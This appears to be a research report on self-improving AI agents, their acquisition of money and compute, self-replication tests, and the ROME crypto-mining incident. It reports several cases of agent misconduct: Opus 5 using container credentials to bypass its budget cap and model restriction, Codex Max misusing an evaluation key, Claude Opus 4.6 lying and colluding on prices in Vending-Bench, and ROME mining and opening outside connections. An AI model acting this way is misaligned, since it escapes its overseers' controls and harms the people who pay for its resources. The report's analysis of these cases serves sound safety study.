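| Benchmark | Before | After | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.1767 | 0.5033 | 39.7% |
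| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.1049 | 0.2697 | 18.4% |
| AIME | 0.3167 | 0.9778 | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.5133 | 0.8333 | 65.8% |
| SkillsBench | 0.0165 | 0.2121 | 19.9% |

The mean is 0.4809. A gain of a given size raises the index more when the starting score is high. Opus 5 gained about as many points on GPQA as on SWE-bench, but the GPQA gain closed a much larger share of the gap. AIME and GPQA together account for about two thirds of Opus 5's index.

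### What six agents achieved and spent

Each agent had $2,500 for its five runs:

| Agent | RSI-Index | Spent | Share of $2,500 | Hours, with final tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4809 | $1,910 | 76% | 44.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4528 | $2,084 | 83% | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.4343 | $1,096 | 44% | 39.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.4093 | $1,343 | 54% | 19.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3321 | $862 | 34% | 17.6 |
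| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2079 | $162 | 6% | 16.0 |

The score improved in 29 of the 30 runs. The exception was GPT-6 Sol on GPQA, where the final system succeeded in three fewer attempts out of 300. GPT-6 Sol ranked last overall but had the highest score on SkillsBench. It also closed 75% of the gap on AIME, although it spent only about $32 per run on average.

Across the six agents, spending and the index have a correlation of about 0.9, largely because the two agents that spent least also scored lowest. Meng and colleagues conclude that spending does not explain the ranking, which is true of the top four, where Opus 5 beat Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek beat Astra while spending less.

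This correlation does not show that the money produced the gains, because an agent that keeps looking for problems will probably both spend more and improve the system more. The two Claude agents worked on their five runs for about 24 and 37 hours, and spent a larger share of that time than the other agents did diagnosing failures and revising the harness. The three GPT agents chose to stop after about 9 to 12 hours. GPT-6 Sol submitted its systems for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench without completing any tests of them.

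Giving the same agent a larger budget better isolates the effect of money. Meng and colleagues repeated four runs with $1,000 each, using Opus 5 and Astra on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Three of the four scores rose, but Astra gained only 7 successful attempts out of 300 on SWE-bench and 5 out of 267 on Terminal-Bench. Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 on Terminal-Bench and succeeded in about 16 fewer attempts out of 267. None of these runs spent its full $1,000, so the cap did not limit them.

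The researchers ran each configuration only once. A repeat could easily change the order of agents with similar scores or reverse the small differences between budgets. The agents could also test their candidates on the benchmark tasks before submitting, so the final scores do not come from held-out tasks. Audits found no forbidden training on test questions in any submission, but an agent could still have favoured changes that happened to suit these particular tasks.

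### Better harnesses and more training

Changes to the harness helped more reliably than training did. When Opus 5 could change only the harness, a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Instruct, gained 0.17 on SWE-bench and 0.12 on Terminal-Bench. When Opus 5 could change only the original model's training data, that model succeeded on 6 more of 300 attempts on SWE-bench and 5 fewer of 267 on Terminal-Bench. The two experiments used different target models, so they do not show how much each kind of change contributed to the gain in the main study.

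Comparisons within the main study support the same conclusion. In ten cases, an agent compared a more heavily trained model with a less trained or untrained one, using the same harness and tasks. The more heavily trained model did worse in eight cases and solved just one more task in the other two. The tests were small, but several agents responded by training less. Opus 5.5 deliberately submitted barely changed models for GPQA and Terminal-Bench.

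The useful harness changes were mostly repairs. For software tasks, agents added checks on the edits before submission. For command-line work, they made the harness recover when the model's output broke off and detect when the model was repeating itself. In a separate run, Opus 5 made similar repairs to the human-built DeepSeek Harness. The number of Terminal-Bench tasks the system solved in all three attempts rose from 15 to 26 out of 89, and most of the improvement came with the first rewrite.

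For AIME and GPQA, the new harnesses sampled several answers to each question and combined them. Like some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, they therefore used more computing per question. The final test does not count against the agent's budget, so the index reflects the extra accuracy but not the extra computing.

Training helped most when the model could not use its tools properly. An early version of DeepSeek's model for SWE-bench produced malformed tool calls. DeepSeek trained it on 227 records of complete task attempts. Under the same harness, the score on 30 tasks rose from 0.344 with the original weights to 0.600 with the trained ones. DeepSeek's finished system had the best SWE-bench score among those of the six agents.

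Poor training data can waste a budget. In a run without internet access, Opus 5 collected about 2,600 records and trained nine models for Terminal-Bench. The data format mixed the model's reasoning into its final messages, and the trained models learned not to reason. After Opus 5 found the mistake, it submitted a model trained on 690 of the original model's own records. The run took 11.5 hours and cost $469, and the submitted model was still slightly worse than the original.

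### A model that works on itself

In another RSIGym run, the open model Qwen3.8-27B was both the researcher and the model to improve. It compared several versions of itself on six SkillsBench tasks. The original scored 0.5816, a version trained on 472 examples scored 0.7500, and one trained on 856 examples scored 0.5833. Qwen submitted the version trained on 472 examples, which scored 0.5626 on all 37 tasks, compared with 0.5666 for the original.

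The apparent gain on six tasks amounted to about one task, so it was weak evidence. The full benchmark is also noisy. The same submitted version had scored 0.5132 in an earlier test on all 37 tasks, with two attempts per task instead of three. A difference of 0.004 is therefore too small to show harm or improvement. Qwen had stopped the full test of the version with 856 examples, so the choice depended on the six-task comparison.

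Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, obtained clearer gains with the same model. Their environment also lets an agent change the weights and the harness, but here each new version of Qwen takes over the research, which Meng and colleagues did not test. A run has up to ten rounds of three hours. Qwen received either no particular goal or a broad one, and could not see its benchmark scores:

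| Goal | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| None in particular | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Work with tools | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |

Every run with a broad goal improved Qwen on a benchmark related to that goal but also made it worse at something else. Qwen had instructions to preserve its other abilities, but RSI-Env accepts any new version that loads and runs, so a version that has lost some of those abilities can still replace the current one.

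In the run with the knowledge goal, Qwen twice improved its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It first changed its harness, which raised the score from 82% to 85%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and trained on them, which raised the score to 88%. Qu and colleagues describe this as sustained recursive improvement because the improved system carried on the research. The result does not show that the first change made Qwen a better researcher. Showing that would require a swap test of the two versions.

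Agents also differed in how much of the 30 hours they used. In the runs without benchmark feedback, Qwen took 25 to 29 hours. When other models did the research on Qwen instead, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after about 1.2 hours and GPT-6 Astra after 4 to 7. But hours are a poor measure of effort. When given no particular goal, Astra used its tools 902 times in 7 hours, while Qwen used its tools 454 times in 29.

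### PostTrainBench and the ten-hour limit

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents hardware and time instead of an account. An agent gets a base model with up to about 4 billion weights, one Nvidia H100 GPU for ten hours, internet access and a target benchmark. It gets no training data or starting code, so it has to build the whole training pipeline itself. The full test combines four base models with seven benchmarks.

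In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model to write short Python functions. Opus started training the model on 203,178 examples, but the training timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete and needed another nine hours. Opus then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a file error and reached 28.7% accuracy. A final round with 30,000 examples raised accuracy to 37.3%. If Opus had estimated the total training time from the first few minutes, it would have saved more than half of the run's ten hours.

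The best agent in the original study, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had trained as assistants. Part of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since the base models reached 18.1% without training when the prompt contained a few solved examples. On narrow tasks, agents sometimes beat the developers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought one model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for the official version, which its developers had also trained for many other uses.

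Scores have since risen. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system, which uses the model GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% with the ordinary Claude Code harness. The TrainExplorer system chooses training methods from a library of over 300 papers and changes one component at a time to see which changes help. The agents in the original study mostly kept to one method, training on worked examples, and adjusted its details.

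As in RSIGym, many agents did not use their whole allocation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two to three hours. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit but abandoned it because agents often stopped before ten hours. More time helped some agents that used it. GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten hours, while Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five.

RSIGym's spending figures leave out the cost of running the agent's model, which Meng and colleagues pay outside the agent's account. PostTrainBench also gives an idea of how large this cost can be. GPU time for its full set of 28 tasks costs up to about $840, and running Opus 4.6 as the researcher costs another $600 to $750.

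### Resources outside the cap

That separate payment created a gap in RSIGym's controls. The container held credentials for the model that ran the agent, and requests made with them were not charged to the agent's account. In one run, Opus 5 found these credentials soon after starting and used them to send requests to about 14 models. It checked its balance before and after and saw no change. The requests also got around a restriction that allowed it to use only Opus 5 to generate data.

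A separate monitoring agent reported the requests, and the researchers stopped the run. By then, Opus 5 had made 15 successful requests, worth about $0.06. Meng and colleagues excluded the run from their results.

The cost was trivial, but the incident shows that a spending cap limits only the resources the account pays for. The authorisation program checked every call to the five services, but these requests did not go through them, so its spending record would have looked normal however many the agent had made. The monitoring agent could detect the problem because it also read the agent's own record of its actions.

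The agents in PostTrainBench had a similar opportunity. Some of its tests use an OpenAI model as a judge, so the agents needed a key to OpenAI's service. Their instructions allowed them to use it only for evaluation. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to use the key to generate training data. At about the seventh hour, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the restriction was probably no longer in the text available to the model.

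If that is right, repeating the rule might have prevented the violation in PostTrainBench. It would not have helped in RSIGym if the agent was looking for a way around the budget, as its balance checks suggest. A more secure design would keep such credentials outside the container and send each request through a program that adds them only for permitted uses. RSIGym already handles the credentials for the companies behind its five services this way, and RSI-Env keeps its credentials outside the part of the system that the agent can edit.

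Technical barriers did work elsewhere in RSIGym. During the run without internet access, Opus 5 tried to direct an evaluation to a model address in its own sandbox, which would have let it record the incoming requests. The network rules blocked the connection, and the agent then made its own practice tasks.

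## Agents that rent servers and try to cover their own costs

The agents in RSIGym could buy only from five services that researchers had set up and paid for. Outside such an environment, an agent has to deal with ordinary companies, which expect their customers to be people.

### What buying a server requires

To rent a server, a buyer needs an identity the seller accepts, a way to pay and an account. The buyer also has to install a working program on the server, and someone has to keep paying. Cloud companies designed these steps for people, who fill in a sign-up form, enter a card number and copy an access key from a web page.

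In April 2026 Cloudflare, which hosts websites and software, and the payments company Stripe removed most of the manual steps. Cloudflare (2026) explains that the user signs in to Stripe and tells a coding agent what to build. The agent searches a catalogue and chooses the services it needs. Stripe then confirms the user's identity to Cloudflare. If the user has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and returns a token, a credential that lets the agent use the account.

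| Requirement | Who meets it |
|---|---|
| Identity | The user signs in, and Stripe vouches for the user |
| Payment | The user adds a card or other method, and Stripe gives the seller a payment token |
| Account | Cloudflare creates it, or the user grants access to an existing one |
| Working program | The agent writes and installs it |
| Renewal | The seller charges the user again, up to a monthly limit |

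The agent does the technical work, but the customer is still a person, who must accept Cloudflare's terms and approve access to any existing account. The person must also add a payment method before the agent can buy a paid plan, according to Stripe's *projects billing*. The agent never receives the card number.

The user can give most of these approvals in advance. Stripe suggests in its documentation that users sign in, link the sellers' accounts and add a payment method before the agent starts, so that browser windows don't interrupt it. A linked account stays authorised until the user removes it. The approvals therefore determine which sellers the agent can buy from, and a user who has given them all may not see each purchase before the agent makes it.

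The main protection after that is the spending limit. Cloudflare says the default is $100 a month for each provider. Kernel, which sells browsers for agents, tells its customers that the default is often $50 and that charges above the limit will fail. Kernel's start-up plan costs $200 a month, so an agent could not buy or renew it until a person raised the limit.

Because the limit applies to each provider separately, an agent that uses three providers can spend $300 a month under a "global" limit of $100. Stripe's documentation gives this example and lists more than 60 providers, so the theoretical maximum is above $6,000 a month. However, Prisma, one of the providers, describes the global limit as a single cap on everything in a project. A user who wants such a cap has to set limits for every provider that add up to the intended total.

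Banna, in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, counted 49 providers in the catalogue in June 2026, 16 of them new. The same update made the service available to Hermes, an open-source agent that its developer, Nous Research, describes as self-improving. An agent that makes lasting changes to itself can therefore obtain servers and databases through an ordinary commercial product. Banna presents the service as a way to build software for customers, and reports no case in which Hermes used it to improve itself.

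Of the five degrees of autonomy over resources, this is the third, buying with someone else's money.

### Paying for each request

Several new protocols let a program pay for one request at a time. This is useful when an agent needs a single answer from a service it will never use again. Accounts are better suited to regular customers, and the fees on a card payment of a fraction of a cent would exceed the payment itself.

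The best known is x402, named after the web status code 402, which means "payment required". A server sends a status code in reply to a browser's request, such as 404 when a page does not exist. The designers of the web reserved 402 for payments, but it had little use for decades because the web had no standard way to pay.

With x402, a server responds to an unpaid request with the code 402 and its payment terms. The agent's wallet software signs an authorisation for the payment, and the agent resends the request with it attached. The seller checks the authorisation and delivers the data or computing. The agent needs a wallet with money in it but no account with the seller.

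Cloudflare offers developers software that handles these exchanges automatically, with or without a person's approval. Its documentation also covers the Machine Payments Protocol, which accepts cards as well as digital currencies and allows recurring payments. A third system, L402, uses bitcoin sent over the Lightning Network, which is designed for small, fast payments. Lightning Labs' *The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact* (2026) describes how the server sends a bill with the code 402, and the agent pays it and receives a cryptographic proof of payment.

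Automatic payment is risky because an agent reads web pages and messages written by strangers, and some may contain instructions meant to make it spend money. HKU SPACE's *Build OpenClaw agents that transact with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes a design based on the assumption that such attacks will sometimes succeed. Software outside the language model restricts whom the agent can pay, in which currency, how much per payment and per session, and for how long.

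Suppose the limits are 10 cents per payment and $5 per session. An attacker who fully controls the model's decisions can then make it waste $5 in 50 payments, all to recipients the owner has allowed. The loss stays at $5 only if the agent cannot start new sessions or change its own limits. RSIGym's budget had a similar weakness, because the agent found credentials that the account did not cover.

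Reports of purchases by agents often leave out a person's role. An artist writing on the CUNY Academic Commons described selling a work to an agent, with a receipt on a blockchain. The agent had no wallet, so the artist sent the payment himself from his own account.

### The OpenClaw agent that rented a server

In February 2026, reports spread that an AI agent had used bitcoin to rent a server and buy language model access for a second agent, which it installed on that server. The first agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's chat apps and lets it act on the user's behalf.

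The story came from Alby, a company that makes bitcoin wallet software. According to MEXC's *Cause for Concern* (2026), an article on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, Alby released a report that named an AI as its author. The article adds that nobody approved the purchases and that "no human even knew it was happening."

Alby's own announcement was more modest and called the episode an experiment, although it also claimed that it included the first autonomous AI purchase recorded at the two companies that sold the server and the model access. The notes to a podcast interview from March, *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, describe the episode as a project by Roland Bewick, a developer at Alby. He had set out to build a system in which one agent could set up another. The purchases were therefore the purpose of the project, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no human knew.

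A person also has to connect an OpenClaw agent to a wallet. Alby's *Bitcoin Payments in OpenClaw* explains the usual arrangement, in which the user creates a connection to a bitcoin wallet and gives the agent the secret that unlocks it. A connection can have a monthly budget. In Alby's example, the agent pays for a podcast search only after the user confirms.

Bewick's agent may have had more freedom than that. But neither the announcement nor the podcast notes mention any income, so the agent was most likely also spending a person's bitcoin. The purchases were easier because the sellers did not check identity. According to the podcast notes, agents cannot upload identity documents, so they need such sellers.

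The only outside confirmation in these accounts comes from the company that sold the model access, which, according to MEXC, called the sale its first documented one to an autonomous agent. This is some evidence that the purchase took place, but weak evidence about who decided to make it. The company sells to customers without accounts, so it would see much the same payment whether an agent had chosen to buy or had followed detailed orders. Alby also had a commercial interest in the story because its products let agents pay in bitcoin.

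The programmer Simon Willison (2026) raised the same difficulty about a different OpenClaw incident that month. He thought such an agent might behave that way by itself, but noted that an owner could also easily prompt the behaviour while keeping full control. The agent's instructions and a complete log of its actions would help settle the question, but Alby's announcement and the podcast notes contain neither.

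An agent with a funded wallet and suitable software can probably rent a server and start another agent on it. But the episode gives no evidence that the second agent renewed its server or paid for anything with money it had earned.

### A budget for thirty days

MEXC also suggests that an agent with an income could pay for its own reproduction. Whether the income would be enough depends on the agent's costs. Suppose a company charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens to use its model, and the agent uses one million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a day.

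| Item | Per day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | $4 | $120 |
| Output tokens | $2 | $60 |
| Server | about $0.33 | $10 |
| Total | about $6.33 | $190 |

The agent must therefore earn $190 in 30 days, after fees, refunds and the cost of any goods it sells. At a profit of $1 per sale, it needs 190 sales, or more than six a day.

The server accounts for only 5% of the total, and most of the money goes on running the model. A harness usually sends the model the history of the task again at every step. If that history averages 50,000 tokens, one million input tokens a day are enough for only 20 steps. An agent that needed 200 steps a day would have to clear $1,810. Discounts for repeated text could lower the bill considerably.

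At $6 a day, an agent that bought all its model access from one provider would reach a $100 spending limit on the 17th day. It could continue by using a second provider, since each has its own limit.

Running a copy of its own model, instead of paying a company for access, would cost an agent much more. GPU time in PostTrainBench cost about $3 an hour. At that rate, one GPU running continuously for 30 days would cost about $2,160, and the largest models need several GPUs.

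### What agents have earned

Anthropic tested how well an AI agent could run a business by putting Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month (*Project Vend*, 2025). The agent looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves.

The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. If the agent had also had to pay the $190 in the example, it would have ended the month about $400 worse off. The agent passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and customers talked it into discounts. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, some of whom enjoyed testing its limits.

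In December 2025 Anthropic reported better results from a second phase, which used newer Claude models, better tools for tracking costs and stock, and another agent as manager. Weeks with a loss became rare, but the agent still relied on people for physical work and for help when customers caused trouble. Because the models and the tools changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

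The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom that same month. Reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock, and it also bought a games console as a promotional item. The business ended more than $1,000 in debt. Customers rarely try this hard to make a shop lose money, but an agent that trades with strangers on the internet will meet some who do.

Simulations let researchers compare models under the same conditions. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who played once. Its results varied widely between runs, and in the worst one it ended with $476, less than it started with. Agents sometimes misread a delivery date, concluded that the business had failed and never recovered.

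A later version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and again starts with $500. The last column below spreads the gain evenly over the year, for comparison with the $190:

| Model | Final balance | Average gain per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $574 | $6 |
| GPT-5.1 | $1,473 | $80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3,839 | $274 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | $409 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $618 |

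These models all came out between early 2025 and February 2026, and the best of them earned more than three times the $190. But the money, customers and suppliers are all simulated. The agent also starts with a working business that has a location and steady demand, which a newly started agent on a rented server would have to find for itself.

Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, which got the highest score, promised refunds it did not pay, lied to suppliers and, in a version with several sellers, agreed on prices with competitors. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. The balance served as the fitness function, and honesty did not count towards it. An agent that has to earn money to keep running would be under similar pressure, since money earned dishonestly would also pay for more computing.

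### Tests of self-replication

Earning money is one of several abilities an agent would need to survive and spread without its developer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, measures such abilities separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced its test suite in *RepliBench* (2025), which contains 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover four areas:

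- **Obtaining resources:** getting money and access to computing, including passing a seller's identity checks.
- **Obtaining weights:** copying a model's weights out of the place where its developer keeps them.
- **Replicating:** getting a working copy to run on another machine.
- **Persisting:** keeping the copy running for a long time and resisting attempts to shut it down.

The tests took place in controlled environments, with simulated services where real ones could have caused harm. None of the five models could complete all the tasks. They could rent machines from cloud providers and copy weights past simple security, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

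The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 of 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Each score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time on a single attempt would score about 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). Allowing ten attempts is fair when failure has no consequences, but a real seller might block an agent after its first false document.

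AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It still judged that an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. Models released since then are probably more capable, so the success rate may now exceed 60%.

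Success rates on separate tasks also overstate the chance of completing the whole sequence. If each of the four areas were a single, independent step with a 60% chance of success, an agent would complete all four 13% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because an agent that is good at one step is often good at the others and may be able to retry. It could be lower because the sequence has many more than four steps and defenders can respond.

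Other experiments have tested only whether a model can copy itself. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave two open models a harness and instructions to make a running copy of themselves. A Llama model with 70 billion weights succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and a Qwen model with 72 billion succeeded in 9 of 10.

The title claims more than the experiment supports. The researchers supplied the machine with the weights already on it, and nobody tried to stop the copying. As in Tierra, the environment gave each copy somewhere to run. On rented hardware, a model of this size would need more than one GPU at full precision, so at the price used above, each copy would have to earn several thousand dollars a month.

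## ROME, the agent that diverted its training hardware to mining

An agent without money can also take computing power without permission, which is the fifth degree of autonomy over resources. In *Let It Flow* (2025), a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent had used some of the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Miners run large numbers of calculations for a digital currency's network, which pays them in that currency.

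### What the team reported

ROME is a language model based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and designed for tasks that take many steps, such as repairing software from a command line. It has 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). ROME solved 57.4% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified and 24.7% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which are good results for a model of its size.

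A typical training task consisted of a written problem, a software environment and tests to check the result. During reinforcement learning, ROME worked on these tasks in sandboxes. The team also recorded other models' attempts at such tasks and used the successful ones as examples for ROME.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and others were traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or a break-in from outside, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs.

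The researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. In one case, the agent had opened a remote-access connection from a machine in Alibaba's cloud to an outside address. Filters on incoming traffic do not stop such a connection, because it starts from the inside. The agent had also used GPUs for mining, which took computing power away from training and raised the team's costs. According to the researchers, neither action was requested in the prompts or required for the tasks.

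The team's sandbox software can limit each sandbox's outgoing traffic. The account of the incident does not explain whether these limits were already in force or, if they were, how the traffic got past them. It also does not explain how an agent working on a task could reach GPUs needed for training.

In response, the team collected the logs and sorted the unsafe behaviour into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of human instructions, and conduct that people could not interpret or audit. They built a system that hides inducements to unsafe behaviour in the prompts, code repositories and tool descriptions of ordinary tasks. For example, it steers an agent that is editing code toward changing protected system files. The team then produced examples of safe behaviour in such situations for later training.

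Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) adds that the researchers tightened the restrictions on the model, but their own account of the incident describes only the new data and the new tests, and gives no figures on whether these helped. The remedy may also fit the problem poorly, since it teaches a model to resist planted temptations, and the team believed that the mining had arisen without them.

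### Missing records and other explanations

The researchers do not say how long the mining lasted, how many GPUs it used or whether it earned anything. They printed no logs and do not identify the task, the outside address or who would have received the proceeds. The recipient would be especially useful to know, because mining software normally has to be given an account for its earnings. An account created by the agent would suggest an attempt to get money, one copied from a public example would suggest imitation, and one belonging to a stranger would suggest an attack.

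The match between the alerts and the agent's activity makes a simple break-in unlikely, since an intruder would have little reason to be active only when the agent ran code. It is weaker evidence against an indirect attack. An outsider could have put hidden instructions in a file the agent read (prompt injection) or hidden mining software in a package it installed. Either way, the agent itself would have started the steps that led to the traffic. The team drew on more than 20,000 public code repositories for its tasks, and one malicious file among them could have been enough. heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that the researchers ruled out prompt injection and other manipulation, but in their own account of the incident they state only that the task prompts did not request the behaviour.

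It is also unclear which model did the mining. The researchers refer to reinforcement learning and its records, which suggests it was ROME. But their account appears in a section on preparing training data and begins with the collection of recorded attempts, which other models also produced. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* therefore suspected one of these other models.

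Another commenter there quotes a follow-up that he attributes to Alibaba. It describes a model investigating unusually high processor use on a server, which decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process for the investigation. If this is accurate, the agent misunderstood its assignment and was not trying to get money. But the quotation is second-hand, and it does not explain the remote connection, the attempts to reach internal machines or the repeated alerts in several runs.

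Others in the discussion suggested, without evidence, that an employee had used the model for mining or that the team had invented the story. Axios reported that the team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to its questions, and no outside investigator appears to have published an examination of the logs by early October 2026. Still, the team had two independent records of the traffic, the firewall's and its own. This makes its report reasonable evidence that an agent ran the code that caused the traffic, but the report is much weaker evidence about why the agent ran it.

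### Why a capable agent might seek resources

The LessWrong post that opened the discussion claimed that the model had concluded that money would help it complete its task. Nothing in the team's account of the incident describes such a conclusion. The claim comes from an older argument, which Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) also connected with ROME. The argument has three steps:

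1. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, such as money, computing power or access to other machines.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will discover this, whatever its goal is.
3. The agent will therefore try to obtain resources, unless something in its training or surroundings outweighs the advantage.

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to acquire resources, protect themselves and improve themselves, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the thesis of instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental goals, which they pursue because they help with other goals.

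Alexander Turner and colleagues put part of the argument in mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent first goes left or right. Going left leads to a single outcome, while going right lets it choose among three others. If the four outcomes receive different rewards at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that always makes the best choice will go right in three cases out of four. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with suitable symmetries, the best behaviour for most reward functions keeps more options open. Money and computing power are useful in the same way because they can serve many purposes.

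The theorem concerns agents that behave perfectly, and no trained model does. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that the tendency also appears in imperfect agents if changing their goal can redirect them toward any of the available outcomes.

A harder problem is that the theorem counts possible reward functions, and developers do not choose them at random. If an agent's actual reward depends on the outcome to the left, the other three options are worth nothing to it. The theorem is therefore a reason for concern when nobody knows an agent's goal, but it does not predict what a particular agent will do.

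The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions the thesis even for randomly chosen desires. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he used decision theory to work out which choices an agent with such desires would tend to make. He found biases toward leaving less to chance, preserving its desires, and making choices that leave more options later. He found no general bias toward acquiring resources or improving itself, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support for Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. The objection, as Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson summarise it in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), is that agents with different goals may also pursue different intermediate steps.

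A defender can reply that Gallow's third bias restores much of the conclusion, because acquiring money often gives an agent more choices later. Developers also tend to give agents long and difficult tasks, for which extra computing power is more useful than for a random desire. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the conclusion depend on the task.

Resources also have a price. Suppose an agent has a probability p of completing its task, and that taking resources would raise this to p + g but carries a probability c that somebody stops the agent. Taking them improves its chances only if:

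(1 − c) × (p + g) > p

If the agent's chance of success without the extra resources (p) is 25% and its chance of getting caught taking them (c) is 10%, the resources must raise its chance of success by at least 2.8 percentage points to be worth taking. If p is already 90%, even resources that made success certain would not be worth the risk. An agent with this goal would have most reason to take resources when it is likely to fail without them and unlikely to get caught.

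### What training does to such behaviour

Alparslan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined toward instrumental goals. They gave 76 written scenarios to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers published versions from throughout its training. The scenarios concern evading shutdown, hacking, making copies, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer expressed instrumental reasoning.

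| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After training on worked examples | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The final version gave 9 such answers, down from 19 before the model was trained on preferences and verifiable rewards. The paper's abstract and text give slightly different p-values for this fall, but all are below 0.05. The peak at step 200 is less certain, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers there. GPT-4o marked 46% of them as instrumental, so random guessing would have matched it about half the time.

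Longer training thus reduced the behaviour in this model, contrary to what the argument might lead one to expect. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training on verifiable rewards mainly narrows a model's answers to the kinds of reasoning that earn the reward. In a preliminary test on a 32-billion-weight model, the rate also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

The study has only limited bearing on ROME. None of its six groups of scenarios directly concerns acquiring money or computing power, and the models only wrote answers, without tools to act on them. A model that reasons about taking resources in an invented scenario may never take them when given access to a command line, and a model can take a harmful action without writing anything that a judge would recognise as instrumental reasoning.

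### A plan or a habit

The first step of the argument is hard to apply to ROME. If the agent's goal was to pass the tests for its task, cryptocurrency could hardly have helped, since the tests checked software and the researchers say the task did not need mining. In the inequality above, g would have been about zero, so any risk of being stopped would have made mining a bad choice. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes the mining as a way to get a high reward, but the team reported no gain in reward from it.

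Mining took computing power away from training, which harmed the team's project. But the speed of later training does not affect an agent trying to complete a single task, so mining was against the agent's own interests only if it slowed that task. The researchers do not say whether it did.

The third step fits better, because a reward for passing tests does not penalise an agent for connecting to outside machines or wasting GPUs. The team added examples of safe behaviour only after seeing the violations.

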